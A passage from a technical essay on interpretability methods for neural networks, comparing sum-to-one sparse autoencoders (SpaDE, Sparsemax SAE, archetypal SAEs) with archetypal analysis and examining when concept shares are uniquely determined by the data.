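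Because of the biases, the length of an activation x also affects which atoms are active if the dictionary has prototypes at several distances in the direction of x. Doubling x doubles 2λ w_i·x but not λ‖w_i‖², so weight moves towards prototypes farther out in that direction. If all prototypes have the same length, the biases cancel and the length of x again determines the purity of the code.

The value of λ determines how quickly weight passes from one atom to another. When two atoms are active and m is the midpoint between their prototypes, the first share is

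z_1 = 1/2 + λ (w_1 − w_2)·(x − m).

The best-fitting mixture of the two prototypes has the same formula with 1/‖w_1 − w_2‖² in place of λ. For the prototypes (4, 0) and (0, 4), the squared distance is 32. With λ = 1/32, the activation (3, 1) gets the shares 0.75 and 0.25, which reconstruct it exactly if the atoms equal the prototypes. With λ = 1/16, the shares are 1 and 0. SpaDE has one λ for the whole dictionary, while the distances between prototypes vary, so the shares can't match the best fit for every pair. Training can partly compensate by moving the atoms away from the prototypes. But an entry of 0.75 measures relative closeness to a prototype, which may differ from the fraction of the activation that the concept makes up.

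### Clusters, parts of speech and images

Hindupur and colleagues compared SpaDE with ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. A JumpReLU SAE sets scores below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Their main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the examples activating an atom that belong to a given concept, and recall is the fraction of the concept's examples that activate the atom. An atom with an F1 of 1 is active on every example of the concept and on nothing else.

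The simplest dataset has six round clusters in two dimensions, each representing a concept and containing a million points. Their centres are 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternately at distances 1 and 3. The three inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the three outer ones, so any straight line that cuts off an inner cluster also cuts off at least one outer cluster. All four SAEs had 128 atoms. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached an F1 of 1.0 on an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE's best atoms reached 1.0 on both, while TopK's did somewhat poorly on both, with about equal scores. Reconstruction errors were similar at comparable sparsity, except that TopK's were clearly lower when many atoms were active, so comparing errors alone would not have shown SpaDE's advantage.

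The next dataset has five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters vary along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions but have the same total variance. TopK explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension. The other three SAEs used more atoms for clusters with more dimensions, and at one setting SpaDE's number of active atoms nearly matched each cluster's dimension.

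This adaptivity makes it hard to compare the sizes of SpaDE's entries between concepts. The active entries sum to one, so their average is one divided by the number of active atoms. With six active atoms the average is 0.17, and with 126 it is 0.008. An entry of 0.008 may belong to a concept that is fully present but needs many atoms to describe it.

The two remaining experiments use activations from trained networks. In one, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar that resembles English, then fitted SAEs with 256 atoms to its 128-dimensional activations. SpaDE's best atoms matched parts of speech with an F1 of 1, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. The researchers chose the other SAEs' best settings from a sweep but reused a setting from the cluster experiments for SpaDE, so the comparison favoured the other SAEs.

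The other network was DINOv2, given images from ten classes. SpaDE had the most specific atoms for every class and reached an F1 of 1 for four of them, including tench (a fish) and French horn. It also found atoms for parts of objects, such as the snouts and ears of dogs. These dictionaries had only 200 atoms for 768 dimensions. A dictionary for a network in superposition needs far more atoms than dimensions, so the experiment gives little evidence of how SpaDE would separate thousands of overlapping concepts.

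### Concepts that exclude each other

Every point in the synthetic data belongs to one cluster, every word in the grammar experiment has one part of speech, and every image has one class label. Hindupur and colleagues list this focus on mutually exclusive concepts as a limitation. They expect their general argument to hold for overlapping concepts but note that the pattern of co-occurrence may differ.

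Shares work best for mutually exclusive concepts. If an activation contains only one concept, that concept's atoms can take all the weight without reducing another concept's share. Suppose two concepts have one atom each, and the first concept's atom has a score of 0.9. When the second concept is absent and its atom scores −0.3, the first atom gets a share of 1. When the second concept is also present and its atom scores 0.9 too, each atom gets a share of 0.5, so the first atom's share has halved although its score hasn't changed.

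The F1 scores would not detect this, because Hindupur and colleagues count an atom as active if its entry exceeds 0.000001. They also treat low co-occurrence between atoms for different concepts as a sign of success. This is reasonable for nouns and verbs, but a text can be both in French and about cooking, so the atoms for these two concepts should be active together.

OthelloGPT is a harder case because its activations represent the state of all 64 squares of the board. Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE on it, including SpaDE, each with 8,192 atoms and roughly 220 active at a time. They used the distance between the codes of consecutive moves to detect illegal moves. The probability that a random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one was about 0.68 for the raw activations and about 0.75 for the best SAE, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best was a Gated SAE,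 which determines separately which atoms are active and how strongly. This is evidence against a general advantage for SpaDE, but only weak evidence against the sum-to-one constraint, because the SAEs also differed in training data scaling and in how well their atoms recovered the board, with F1 scores from 0.464 to 0.938.

Cao and colleagues also tried a variant of SpaDE that scores prototypes by cosine similarity and has no λ. Its scores lie between −1 and 1, which limits the gaps between them. The average number of active atoms stayed between about 16 and 183, regardless of the strength of the penalty.

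### The cross-attention Sparsemax SAE

Wang and colleagues based their Sparsemax SAE (CVPR 2026) on the attention mechanism of transformers. Attention compares a query vector with a set of key vectors and uses the results as weights to mix a set of value vectors. In the Sparsemax SAE, the query comes from the activation x, and each learned concept vector supplies one key and one value. A concept's score is the inner product of its key and the query, divided by the square root of the dimension. Sparsemax turns the scores into shares, and the reconstruction is the sum of the values weighted by these shares. The values therefore serve as the atoms. Training minimizes only the reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty.

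These scores are linear in x and have no bias, so lengthening an activation without changing its direction tends to make its code purer, and an activation of zero gives every concept the same share. Wang and colleagues interpret the number of active concepts as a measure of an input's complexity, since an input with many concepts should produce many similar scores. But short activations also produce similar scores. For example, halving the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 activates a third concept, even though the activation's direction is the same. The count can therefore measure complexity only when the activations have similar lengths.

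For text, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with four dictionary sizes on the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The Sparsemax SAE had the lowest reconstruction error at every size on both test sets. With 3,072 atoms, its normalized error on web text was 0.005, compared with 0.014 for TopK. With 6,144 atoms, the errors rose to 0.038 for Sparsemax and 0.059 for TopK. A larger dictionary can represent everything a smaller one can, so this increase suggests a problem in training or evaluation. The TopK SAEs used 32 atoms per token, but the paper doesn't report how many the Sparsemax SAE used on GPT-2. Its error may have been lower because it used more atoms.

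A second measure replaces GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions and records the change in cross-entropy, the model's loss when it predicts the next token. These are the results on web text:

| SAE | 3,072 atoms | 6,144 atoms | 12,288 atoms | 24,576 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | −4.709 | −4.656 | −4.614 | −1.562 |
| JumpReLU | −0.586 | −1.300 | −0.928 | −1.151 |
| Gated | −1.738 | −1.422 | −2.679 | −1.309 |
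| TopK | 0.209 | −1.778 | 0.306 | −1.261 |
| BatchTopK | 0.196 | −1.742 | 0.302 | −1.740 |
| Sparsemax | 0.031 | −1.516 | 0.012 | −0.395 |

BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more atoms than others. The paper doesn't define the sign, but negative numbers presumably mean that the reconstruction made GPT-2's predictions worse. The positive numbers for TopK would then mean that replacing the activations improved the predictions, which is surprising and unexplained.

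Wang and colleagues write that their SAE has less degradation at all dictionary sizes. If values closer to zero are better, this is true of three of the four sizes on web text and all four on a second test set of Wikipedia articles. The exception is 6,144 atoms on web text, where JumpReLU and Gated SAEs did better and the Sparsemax SAE's change in loss was −1.516. In natural-log units, this divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 4.5. With 24,576 atoms, the reconstruction error is almost the same, 0.039 instead of 0.038, but the change in loss is only −0.395. A low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that the code preserves the information the model needs.

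The image experiments use CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Wang and colleagues selected the concepts most often active on each class's training images, rebuilt CLIP's activations from those concepts alone, and measured how well CLIP could still classify the images. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the Sparsemax SAE reached 10.9 percent accuracy with one concept per class, compared with 5.6 percent for the best competitor. With 50 concepts per class, the figures were 59.9 and 58.5 percent. CLIP's original activations gave 67.3 percent. The Sparsemax SAE had the best average across all the datasets, but not the best result on every one.

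In an ablation on ImageNet, most of the improvement over a ReLU SAE came from sparsemax. With 50 concepts per class, the ReLU SAE scored 34.9 percent. Adding only cross-attention raised this to 36.3 percent, while using only sparsemax raised it to 55.3 percent. TopK scored 56.1 percent, so another form of competition between atoms works about as well with this many concepts. With a single concept, sparsemax alone scored 7.9 percent and TopK 3.4 percent. Forcing the weights to sum to one may help concentrate a class in a few atoms, but the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the other differences between sparsemax and TopK.

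Wang and colleagues show some failures that are relevant to reading the shares. For a picture of a child eating an apple, the top concepts included several similar ones for babies and girls, and the SAE didn't recognize the apple. Near-duplicates like these lower each other's shares. Suppose that only two atoms are active and have equal scores, so each gets a share of 0.5. If three near-identical atoms with that score replace the first one, each of the four active atoms gets 0.25. Each duplicate then has half the share that the single atom had, although the three together have 0.75.

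### What the size of an entry measures

Researchers initially hoped that the magnitude of an SAE feature would indicate something like intensity or confidence, according to *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire. Neither the SpaDE paper nor the Sparsemax SAE paper tests whether the size of a code entry tracks how strongly a concept is present. The F1 scores treat entries of 0.001 and 0.9 alike, and the CLIP experiment selects concepts by how often they are active. Reconstruction error does depend on the sizes of the entries, but only through their combined effect, so an SAE can reconstruct an activation well with either one atom at 0.6 or three near-duplicate atoms at 0.2 each.

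A direct test would need activations with known amounts of several concepts. The synthetic clusters don't provide these, because each point has only a label. Researchers could instead generate activations as sums of concept vectors, increase the amount of one concept while holding the others fixed, and check whether its entry rises steadily. They could then hold that concept fixed and increase another. The first concept's entry should stay the same if it is an amount, or fall with the concept's true fraction of the total if it is a share. Repeating both measurements with activations twice as long would show how much length alone changes the entry.

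## Archetypal dictionaries, which constrain the atoms

Archetypal SAEs apply the sum-to-one constraint to the weights that form each atom, not to the codes. The idea comes from classical archetypal analysis, which constrains both.

### Archetypal analysis

The method grew out of air pollution research. Cutler and Breiman (1994), in *Archetypal Analysis*, explain that the US Environmental Protection Agency had funded computer models of how ozone forms, and that simulating one day took about a day. Researchers could model only a few days, so they needed days that represented the range of conditions. Principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't provide such examples, because its components need not resemble anything in the data. When Cutler and Breiman applied PCA to head measurements of 200 Swiss soldiers, some of the components had negative distances between two points on the head.

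They therefore used mixtures in both directions, forming archetypes from data points and approximating data points by archetypes:

d_i = Σ_n w_in x_n and x_n ≈ Σ_i z_ni d_i.

Here z_ni is the share of atom i in data point n. The method chooses both sets of weights to minimize the total squared error,

Σ_n ‖x_n − Σ_i z_ni d_i‖².

Cutler and Breiman applied archetypal analysis to nine measurements of weather and air quality on 330 days in Los Angeles. One of their three archetypes was a hot summer day with ozone in the 92nd percentile. The shares of the three archetypes predicted 85 percent of the variance in ozone but only 37 percent of the variance in visibility, so describing data by archetype shares can capture one variable well and lose most of another.

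### The algorithm

Minimizing the error over both sets of weights at once is difficult, but it is easy to find the best weights of one kind while the others stay fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates:

1. Choose data points at random as the initial archetypes.
2. Keep the archetypes fixed and find the mixture of them nearest to each data point. This gives the codes.
3. Keep the codes fixed and update the archetypes one at a time. For each, calculate the position that would minimize the error if there were no constraint, then move the archetype to the nearest point in the convex hull of the data.
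4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

Steps 2 and 3 both find the point of a convex hull nearest to a target. Chen, Mairal and Harchaoui (2014), in *Fast and Robust Archetypal Analysis for Representation Learning*, speed up this search using the fact that most weights in the solution are usually zero. An archetype is therefore typically a mixture of a few data points, which a researcher can inspect individually.

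### Why archetypes lie at the edge of the data

Suppose the data are the numbers 0, 2 and 10. The best single archetype is their mean, 4. With two archetypes at 2 and 10, the mixture nearest to 0 is 2, which leaves an error of 2. Moving the lower archetype to 0 removes this error, and mixtures of the two archetypes can still produce every value from 2 to 10.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. If an archetype is inside the convex hull of the data, we can move it directly away from another archetype until it reaches the boundary. The archetypes' new hull contains their old one, so no data point's error increases. Some best solution therefore has every archetype on the boundary, as long as there are at least two archetypes and fewer archetypes than data points on the boundary. Archetypes can't go beyond the boundary, so if every data point is a mixture of several pure conditions,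 the archetypes are mixtures too.

Because archetypes move toward the edge of the data, the method is sensitive to outliers. Suppose the data range from 0 to 10, with an archetype at each end, so each has a share of 0.5 in the value 5. If we add a faulty measurement of 100, the upper archetype moves there and its share falls to 0.05. Chen and colleagues reduce the influence of outliers with the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors, while squared error grows quadratically. This helps when covering the outlier would make other points fit worse, but not here, because archetypes at 0 and 100 reconstruct every value exactly.

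As in any sum-to-one dictionary, the shares also depend on which other archetypes there are, and adding a third archetype can move the first two. According to Alcacer and colleagues, there is no universally accepted way to choose the number of archetypes. With more archetypes, the algorithm is also more likely to stop at a solution that isn't the best one. On the Swiss head data, this never happened in 500 random starts with two archetypes, but it happened in 27 percent of starts with three and 73 percent with five. Repeating the procedure is an adequate remedy for datasets this small. In all of Cutler and Breiman's examples, the best solution appeared within the first five starts.

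### From archetypes to archetypal SAEs

Inconsistency between training runs is a bigger problem for SAEs. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 atoms on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random initial weights, and found that just 30 percent of the features were shared across runs. A concept that disappears when the SAE is retrained may reflect the training run more than the network.

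Fel and colleagues designed the archetypal SAE to reduce this problem. Their stability score is the average cosine similarity between atoms from two training runs, paired to make that average as high as possible. TopK SAEs for DINOv2 scored 0.542. In *Archetypal SAEs*, a blog post about the work, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) interpret scores like this to mean that retraining replaces almost half of the concepts. But an average can't show this, because the score would be the same if every atom were about 57 degrees from its partner.

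In matrix form, the archetypal dictionary is D = WA, where the rows of A are activations and each row of W holds the weights of one atom. For 2,000 atoms and the roughly 250 million image patches in the DINOv2 training data, W would have 500 billion entries. Fel and colleagues therefore replace A with a smaller matrix C of 32,000 centroids from k-means clustering, each the average of a cluster of about 7,800 patches. Training adjusts W but not C. After each step, it sets negative weights in W to zero and divides each row by its sum.

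The centroids lie inside the data, so mixtures of them can't reach its edge. The relaxed archetypal SAE makes up for this with a learned residual,

D = WC + Λ,

where each row of Λ can have a length of at most δ. The main comparison on DINOv2 used dictionaries of 2,000 atoms:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Distance to nearest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
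| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 |
| Convex nonnegative matrix factorization | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 |

The last column is one minus the cosine similarity between each atom and its most similar real activation, averaged over the atoms. The relaxed archetypal SAE was as stable as the older factorization method and reconstructed the activations almost as well as the TopK SAE.

Two other tests don't depend on comparing runs. In one, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems, and checked whether a single atom could detect each object. With DINOv2, accuracy was 95 percent for the archetypal SAE and 81 percent for TopK. If each collage shows four of 20 possible objects, an atom that never activates is right about any one object 80 percent of the time, so TopK did only slightly better than that.

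The other test compared atoms with the directions an image classifier uses to recognize its classes. For the vision model ConvNeXt, with 32,000 atoms, the average similarity between a class direction and its best-matching atom was 0.56 for a relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.17 for TopK. With 512 atoms, the relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.12 and TopK still scored 0.17, so the advantage depends on the size of the dictionary.

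### Code entries are still amounts

The codes of an archetypal SAE come from an ordinary encoder, such as TopK, so their entries are amounts. Suppose an atom is an equal mixture of the activations (4, 0) and (0, 4), so it lies at (2, 2). An activation of (3, 3) gets an entry of 1.5, and (6, 6) gets 3. If no other atoms are active, both reconstructions are exact.

We can also write the reconstruction in terms of the data points that form the atoms:

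Σ_i z_i d_i = Σ_n (Σ_i z_i w_in) x_n.

The weights in parentheses add up to Σ_i z_i, the sum of the code's entries. Only a sum of one, as in classical archetypal analysis, guarantees that the reconstruction is a mixture of data points. The residual in the relaxed version adds another term but doesn't constrain the sum.

Without a fixed total, atoms are also under less pressure to move to the edge of the data, because a larger entry has the same effect as moving an atom farther from the origin in the same direction. Alcacer and colleagues point out that the atoms in archetypal SAEs aren't archetypes in the usual sense of extreme cases, since nothing pushes them outward and the candidates are cluster centres.

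To compare the contributions of two atoms, a researcher should multiply each entry by the length of its atom, because the published pseudocode doesn't rescale atoms to length one and averaging different activations makes an atom shorter. For example, the atom at (2, 2) has a length of about 2.8, although both of its components have a length of 4.

### Stability without convergence

Initialization explains the stability results more simply than the convex hull does. In the pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix, so each atom starts equal to one centroid. If two runs use the same centroids, their dictionaries are identical before training begins. The TopK SAEs in the comparison started from different random dictionaries.

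In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs with different starting points become more similar during training. Runs with the same starting point may agree simply because neither has moved far, so only stabilization is evidence that the data lead to a particular dictionary.

To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the constraint, they trained a TopK SAE whose atoms started at the k-means centroids but could then move freely. They used DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits and activations from the middle layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The Hungarian distance in the table is the average cosine distance between atoms after the best one-to-one matching, so lower values mean more similar runs.

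| SAE | Vision: distance | Vision: variance explained | Pythia-160m: distance | Pythia-160m: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared k-means start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared k-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The shared start alone made TopK runs much more similar. Adding the archetypal constraint made them less similar and worsened the reconstruction, especially on Pythia. Brzozowski and Chung report a fourth condition, an archetypal SAE with the constraint switched off, which had exactly the same results as TopK with the shared start. These two are the same model implemented in different ways, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

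A distance of 0.068 corresponds to a stability of about 0.93 on Fel and colleagues' scale, the score their relaxed archetypal SAE achieved. The datasets differ, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it shows that an unconstrained SAE with a shared starting point can reach such a score.

In a separate experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung tracked pairs of runs over 50 million tokens. They measured the average distance from each atom to the nearest atom in the other run. This takes less compute than the measure used in the table, but the values aren't directly comparable with those in the table. TopK runs with random starts ended about 0.17 apart. Archetypal runs with random weights in W started about 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart, so they did converge, but more slowly than the TopK runs.

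This comparison may be unfair to the archetypal SAE. Random weights spread over thousands of centroids produce atoms close to the overall average, which could be a poor place to start. A better test would run k-means separately for each SAE, so that every atom starts at a sensible centroid but no two runs start from the same dictionary. Brzozowski and Chung don't report this experiment. If the archetypal runs became more similar than TopK runs with the same starts, the constraint would be partly responsible.

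Fel and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for stability, but it doesn't fill the gap. They prove that if two datasets differ by at most ε, the distance between their archetypal dictionaries is at most

√k ε + 2√k min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖),

where k is the number of atoms and ‖A‖ and ‖A′‖ are the overall sizes of the two data matrices. When the datasets are identical, ε is zero but the second term remains. No archetypal dictionary can be larger than √k‖A‖, so any two dictionaries from the same data are within 2√k‖A‖ of each other anyway. The bound therefore allows two runs on the same data to find completely different dictionaries.

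The ablation is small, covering one class of images and one layer of one language model. It compares pairs of runs and doesn't vary the training settings. Its vision SAEs explained less than 60 percent of the variance, compared with almost 90 percent in the original paper, and longer training could change the ranking. The ablation also doesn't repeat the collage and classifier tests, so we don't know whether a TopK SAE with a k-means start would do as well on those. Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. The evidence so far supports the claim that archetypal SAEs are stable when runs share centroids, but not the claim that the convex hull causes this stability.

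### The effect of centring

Cosine similarity can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If 10 is the average of the first coordinate, subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Brzozowski and Chung found this effect among their k-means centroids. The average similarity between two centroids was 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia, and centring the activations reduced both to about zero. They centred the activations in their experiments, so the distances in the table don't have this problem.

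It is unclear whether the original results used centred activations. Fel and colleagues write that they standardized the activations, which includes centring, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the code library. The notebook may differ from the code that produced the published numbers.

Fel and colleagues report each dictionary's stable rank, which measures how many directions its atoms spread over and gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. The inverse of the stable rank is the fraction of the atoms' total squared length that lies along their strongest common direction. This fraction is 17 percent for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.7 percent for TopK. A shared offset could produce such a difference. But if two runs had only this component in common, their atoms would have a similarity of roughly 0.17, so an offset alone is unlikely to explain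 a stability of 0.927.

Centring also weakens the constraint. The average of centred activations is zero, so zero is in their convex hull. If the activations vary in every dimension, the hull also contains a small ball around zero. An atom in that ball can point in any direction, and a large code entry can compensate for its short length. For example, the hull of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) is a diamond around zero, which contains short atoms in every direction. The same applies to k-means centroids of centred data, because their average, weighted by cluster size, is also zero.

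Fel and colleagues argue that the convex hull excludes directions unrelated to the data. When activations are centred, however, the hull limits only the lengths of the atoms. Classical archetypal analysis avoids this problem because its codes must sum to one, so short atoms can't reconstruct distant data points. In an archetypal SAE, atoms may still stay close to real activations because they start at centroids and training doesn't move them far.

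### What a convex-hull atom says about a concept

The weights in W show which centroids each atom is built from. If an atom has a weight of 0.8 on one centroid and 0.2 on another, it is the weighted average of the two, and a researcher can trace it to the image patches in both clusters. An ordinary SAE atom has no such weights, and researchers usually interpret it from the inputs that activate it most.

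A weighted average doesn't have to resemble any of its parts. If an atom is an equal mixture of ten perpendicular activations of the same length, its cosine similarity to each is only 0.32. Showing that an atom is close to real activations therefore requires a direct measurement, such as the distance of 0.060 in Fel and colleagues' comparison. That figure is an average over the dictionary, so the distance is worth checking for any atom that matters to a conclusion.

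In the relaxed version, the residual has no such origin, and its effect depends on the length of the mixture it modifies. A residual of length 1 can turn the atom by at most about 6 degrees if the mixture has length 10, and by at most 30 degrees if the mixture has length 2. If the mixture is shorter than the residual, the atom can point in any direction, and we can no longer learn much about it from the weights in W.

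Even an atom close to real activations may not correspond to a concept the network uses. K-means finds a centre for any group of similar patches, whether or not later layers treat the group as a unit. The comparison with classifier directions provides some evidence of use, but only for the classes in that test. To test a particular atom, researchers would have to change its amount in the activation and see whether the output changes as expected.

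## When the data determine the shares

A share of 0.75 is informative about an activation only if every equally good dictionary gives the same value. Requiring the weights to sum to one does not guarantee this.

### Larger atoms and flatter shares

Suppose the data lie on a line between 0 and 1, and the two atoms are at 0 and 1. The data point 0 has the code (1, 0), so it looks like a pure example of the first concept. If the atoms are moved to −0.5 and 1.5, the same point is 0.75 × (−0.5) + 0.25 × 1.5, which makes it a 75/25 mixture. All the other data points still have exact codes.

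Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, give a general version of this construction. Let d̄ be the average of the K atoms and α any positive number. The new atoms and codes are

d_i′ = d_i + α(d_i − d̄) and z_i′ = (z_i + α/K) / (1 + α).

The atoms move away from their average, and the codes move towards equal shares. The new shares are positive and sum to one. The reconstruction also stays the same, because each atom's distance from d̄ grows by a factor of 1 + α, which cancels the division in the codes:

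Σ z_i′ (d_i′ − d̄) = Σ (z_i + α/K)(d_i − d̄) = Σ z_i (d_i − d̄).

The α/K term disappears because the differences d_i − d̄ add up to zero. The example on the line has α = 1.

Reconstruction error therefore can't show which atoms are right, because the larger hull contains the smaller one and fits any new data at least as well. This expansion preserves the order of the shares, but others don't. For example, if the first atom stays at 0 and the second moves from 1 to 3, the point 0.6 changes from a 40/60 mixture to an 80/20 mixture. Chemists face the same ambiguity when they separate the spectra of an acid and its base in a titration.

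### Pure samples

The simplest extra condition is separability, which requires that for every atom, the data contain at least one pure sample, in which that atom has a share of one. In remote sensing, this means that each material fills at least one pixel alone. Vu Thanh (2024) explains in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* that this can fail because a satellite pixel may cover several square metres and several materials. In topic modelling, separability means that each topic has an anchor word that belongs to no other topic.

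If the data are separable, the atoms are the corners of the data's convex hull. This is the only solution in which every atom is a data point, because a corner isn't a mixture of other data points and so has to be an atom itself. Requiring atoms to be data points rules out the atoms at −0.5 and 1.5, where there are no data. *Maximum Volume Inscribed Ellipsoid* (2017) describes the solution as the largest simplex that fits inside the data's hull. Fast algorithms can find this solution, and some provably tolerate noise.

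According to *Non-negative Matrix Factorization via Archetypal Analysis* (2017), the drawback is that in practice we don't know whether the data are separable. Data on a line give no hint, since they have two endpoints whether or not those endpoints are pure. Suppose the pure types are at 0 and 1, but the samples range only from 0.2 to 0.8. Archetypal analysis keeps its atoms within the range of the data, so it puts them at 0.2 and 0.8. It then treats the sample at 0.2 as pure, though it is an 80/20 mixture, and gives a sample at 0.35 shares of 75/25 instead of 65/35. These shares are wrong even though the fit is exact and the solution is unique.

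*A geometric approach to archetypal analysis and non-negative matrix factorization* (2014) covers a stricter version in which each archetype must be a single data point. This makes the archetypes easier to find, but it doesn't help when the data lack a pure sample.

### Scattered codes and the smallest hull

Without pure samples, the true atoms lie outside the data, and we need a rule for how far out to put them. *Algorithms and Comparisons of Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Volume Regularization* (2019) explains that searches for pure pixels fail in this case, but that choosing the hull with the smallest volume can still recover the atoms. Minimizing volume doesn't help on a line, where the smallest interval around the data again runs from 0.2 to 0.8. But with three or more atoms, the data can touch the sides of the true hull without reaching its corners, and this can be enough to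 determine the hull.

The possible codes for three atoms form a triangle, and the largest circle inside it touches each side at the midpoint. The codes are sufficiently scattered if their convex hull contains this circle and they meet a mild technical condition that rules out ties. For K atoms, the circle becomes the ball of all codes with Σ z_i² ≤ 1/(K − 1). The theorem is that if the codes are sufficiently scattered and the atoms are linearly independent, the exact factorization with the smallest volume is unique, apart from the order of the atoms.

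For example, suppose each side of the triangle has two samples, which mix that side's corners 75/25 and 25/75. The hull of these six samples contains the circle, so minimum volume recovers the true atoms even though no sample is more than 75 percent pure.

If the mixtures are 60/40 and 40/60 instead, their hull no longer contains the whole circle. A triangle pointing the other way, with 64 percent of the true triangle's area, contains all six samples, so the smallest enclosing triangle isn't the true one. In this smaller triangle, the sample with true shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has shares of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Both triangles reconstruct all the data exactly.

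The change happens when the purest samples are two-thirds pure. In general, the ball extends to a share of 2/K for every atom, so scattered codes must reach at least that share. It is 100 percent for two atoms and 20 percent for ten. Each atom must also be absent from at least K − 1 samples. Expanding the atoms violates this requirement because it gives every atom a positive share in every sample.

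Even when the theorem applies, the smallest hull can be hard to find. Standard algorithms may stop at a larger one, and Abdolali and Gillis point out that checking whether codes are sufficiently scattered is computationally intractable in general. With noisy data, researchers minimize the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the hull's volume, and the shares depend on the multiple they choose.

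Abdolali, Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, write that the effect of noise is not well understood. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) has since studied this effect. *Probabilistic Simplex Component Analysis* (2021) instead uses a statistical model of the data, and proves that the maximum-likelihood estimate identifies the atoms exactly, given unlimited noisy data from that model.

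Vu Thanh and colleagues instead propose limiting the range of each coordinate of the atoms. Film ratings, for example, can't be lower than 1 or higher than 5. If values on the line can't be below 0 or above 1, and the data include both endpoints, the atoms must be at 0 and 1. Their theorem still requires the codes to be sufficiently scattered, and the atoms must have enough coordinates at the limits. Neural network activations usually have no natural limits like these.

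### Counting points on the facets

The minimum-volume criterion depends only on the outermost samples. Abdolali and Gillis also count the samples on each facet (a side in two dimensions, a flat face in higher dimensions). Their facet-based condition requires every facet of the true hull to contain at least s distinct samples, spread out enough to determine the facet, where s is at least the rank of the data matrix. Every other facet of the data's own hull must contain fewer than s samples. They prove that only one set of atoms can satisfy this condition.

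Adding a 50/50 mixture to each side of the 60/40 example gives the true triangle three samples per side. The smaller triangle still has only two, so counting samples per side identifies the true triangle, but minimizing volume does not. In the 75/25 example, both triangles have two samples per side, so of the two criteria, only minimum volume distinguishes them.

The facet-based condition doesn't require linearly independent atoms. It can identify the four corners of a square, for example, which the minimum-volume theorem can't. But the methods that search for facets don't scale easily to large dictionaries. Abdolali and Gillis find one facet at a time by integer programming, and Abdolali and colleagues report that a related method, which lists every facet of the data's hull, is limited to around ten atoms.

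### More atoms than dimensions

When a dictionary has more atoms than the activations have dimensions, as is usual for neural networks, the shares can be ambiguous even if we know the atoms exactly. Suppose the atoms are the corners of a square, A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0), C = (1, 1) and D = (0, 1). The centre is half A and half C, but it is also half B and half D. These two codes are both exact and equally sparse, yet they have no concept in common. Any weighted average of them is also exact, so the share of A could be anything from 0 to 0.5.

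Larger dictionaries leave much more freedom. An exact sum-to-one code for a 768-dimensional activation must satisfy 769 equations. With 32,000 atoms, the code of an activation inside the hull can vary in 31,231 independent directions without changing the reconstruction. An SAE's encoder returns only one code, so the ambiguity isn't visible in its output. For a fixed dictionary, researchers could calculate the smallest and largest share each concept can have in any exact code. A wide range would mean the activation doesn't determine that share.

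Some activations have a unique code. Abdolali and Gillis cite the criterion that, when the atoms are known, a point's code is unique if and only if the point lies on a k-dimensional face of the hull with k + 1 corners. Each side of the square is one-dimensional and has two corners, so points on the sides have unique codes. The square itself is two-dimensional but has four corners rather than three, so points inside it have more than one code.

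In high dimensions, sparse mixtures can meet this criterion even with thousands of atoms. Suppose every atom has length 1 and the inner product of any two different atoms is smaller than 1/15 in absolute value. Then for any eight atoms, there is a vector u whose inner product is exactly 1 with each of them and less than 1 with every other atom. A mixture of the eight also has an inner product of 1 with u. Giving any weight to another atom would lower this value, so the mixture has no other sum-to-one code, sparse or not. The atoms need these properties only after some shift of the origin, because shifts don't affect shares.

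This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is strict. Among 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the largest inner product is about 0.2. The argument also assumes an exact mixture. An activation that is only close to the face may have other codes that fit it just as well.

### Sparsity and locality

When several codes fit, a common choice is the one with the fewest active atoms. This rule leaves a tie at the centre of the square and can leave one at other points. For example, the point (0.5, 0.25) has a code with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for A, B and C, and another with shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for A, B and D, and no exact code uses fewer than three atoms. Finding the sparsest code is also computationally hard in general, and the usual substitute, a penalty on the sum of the entries, has no effect when that sum is fixed.

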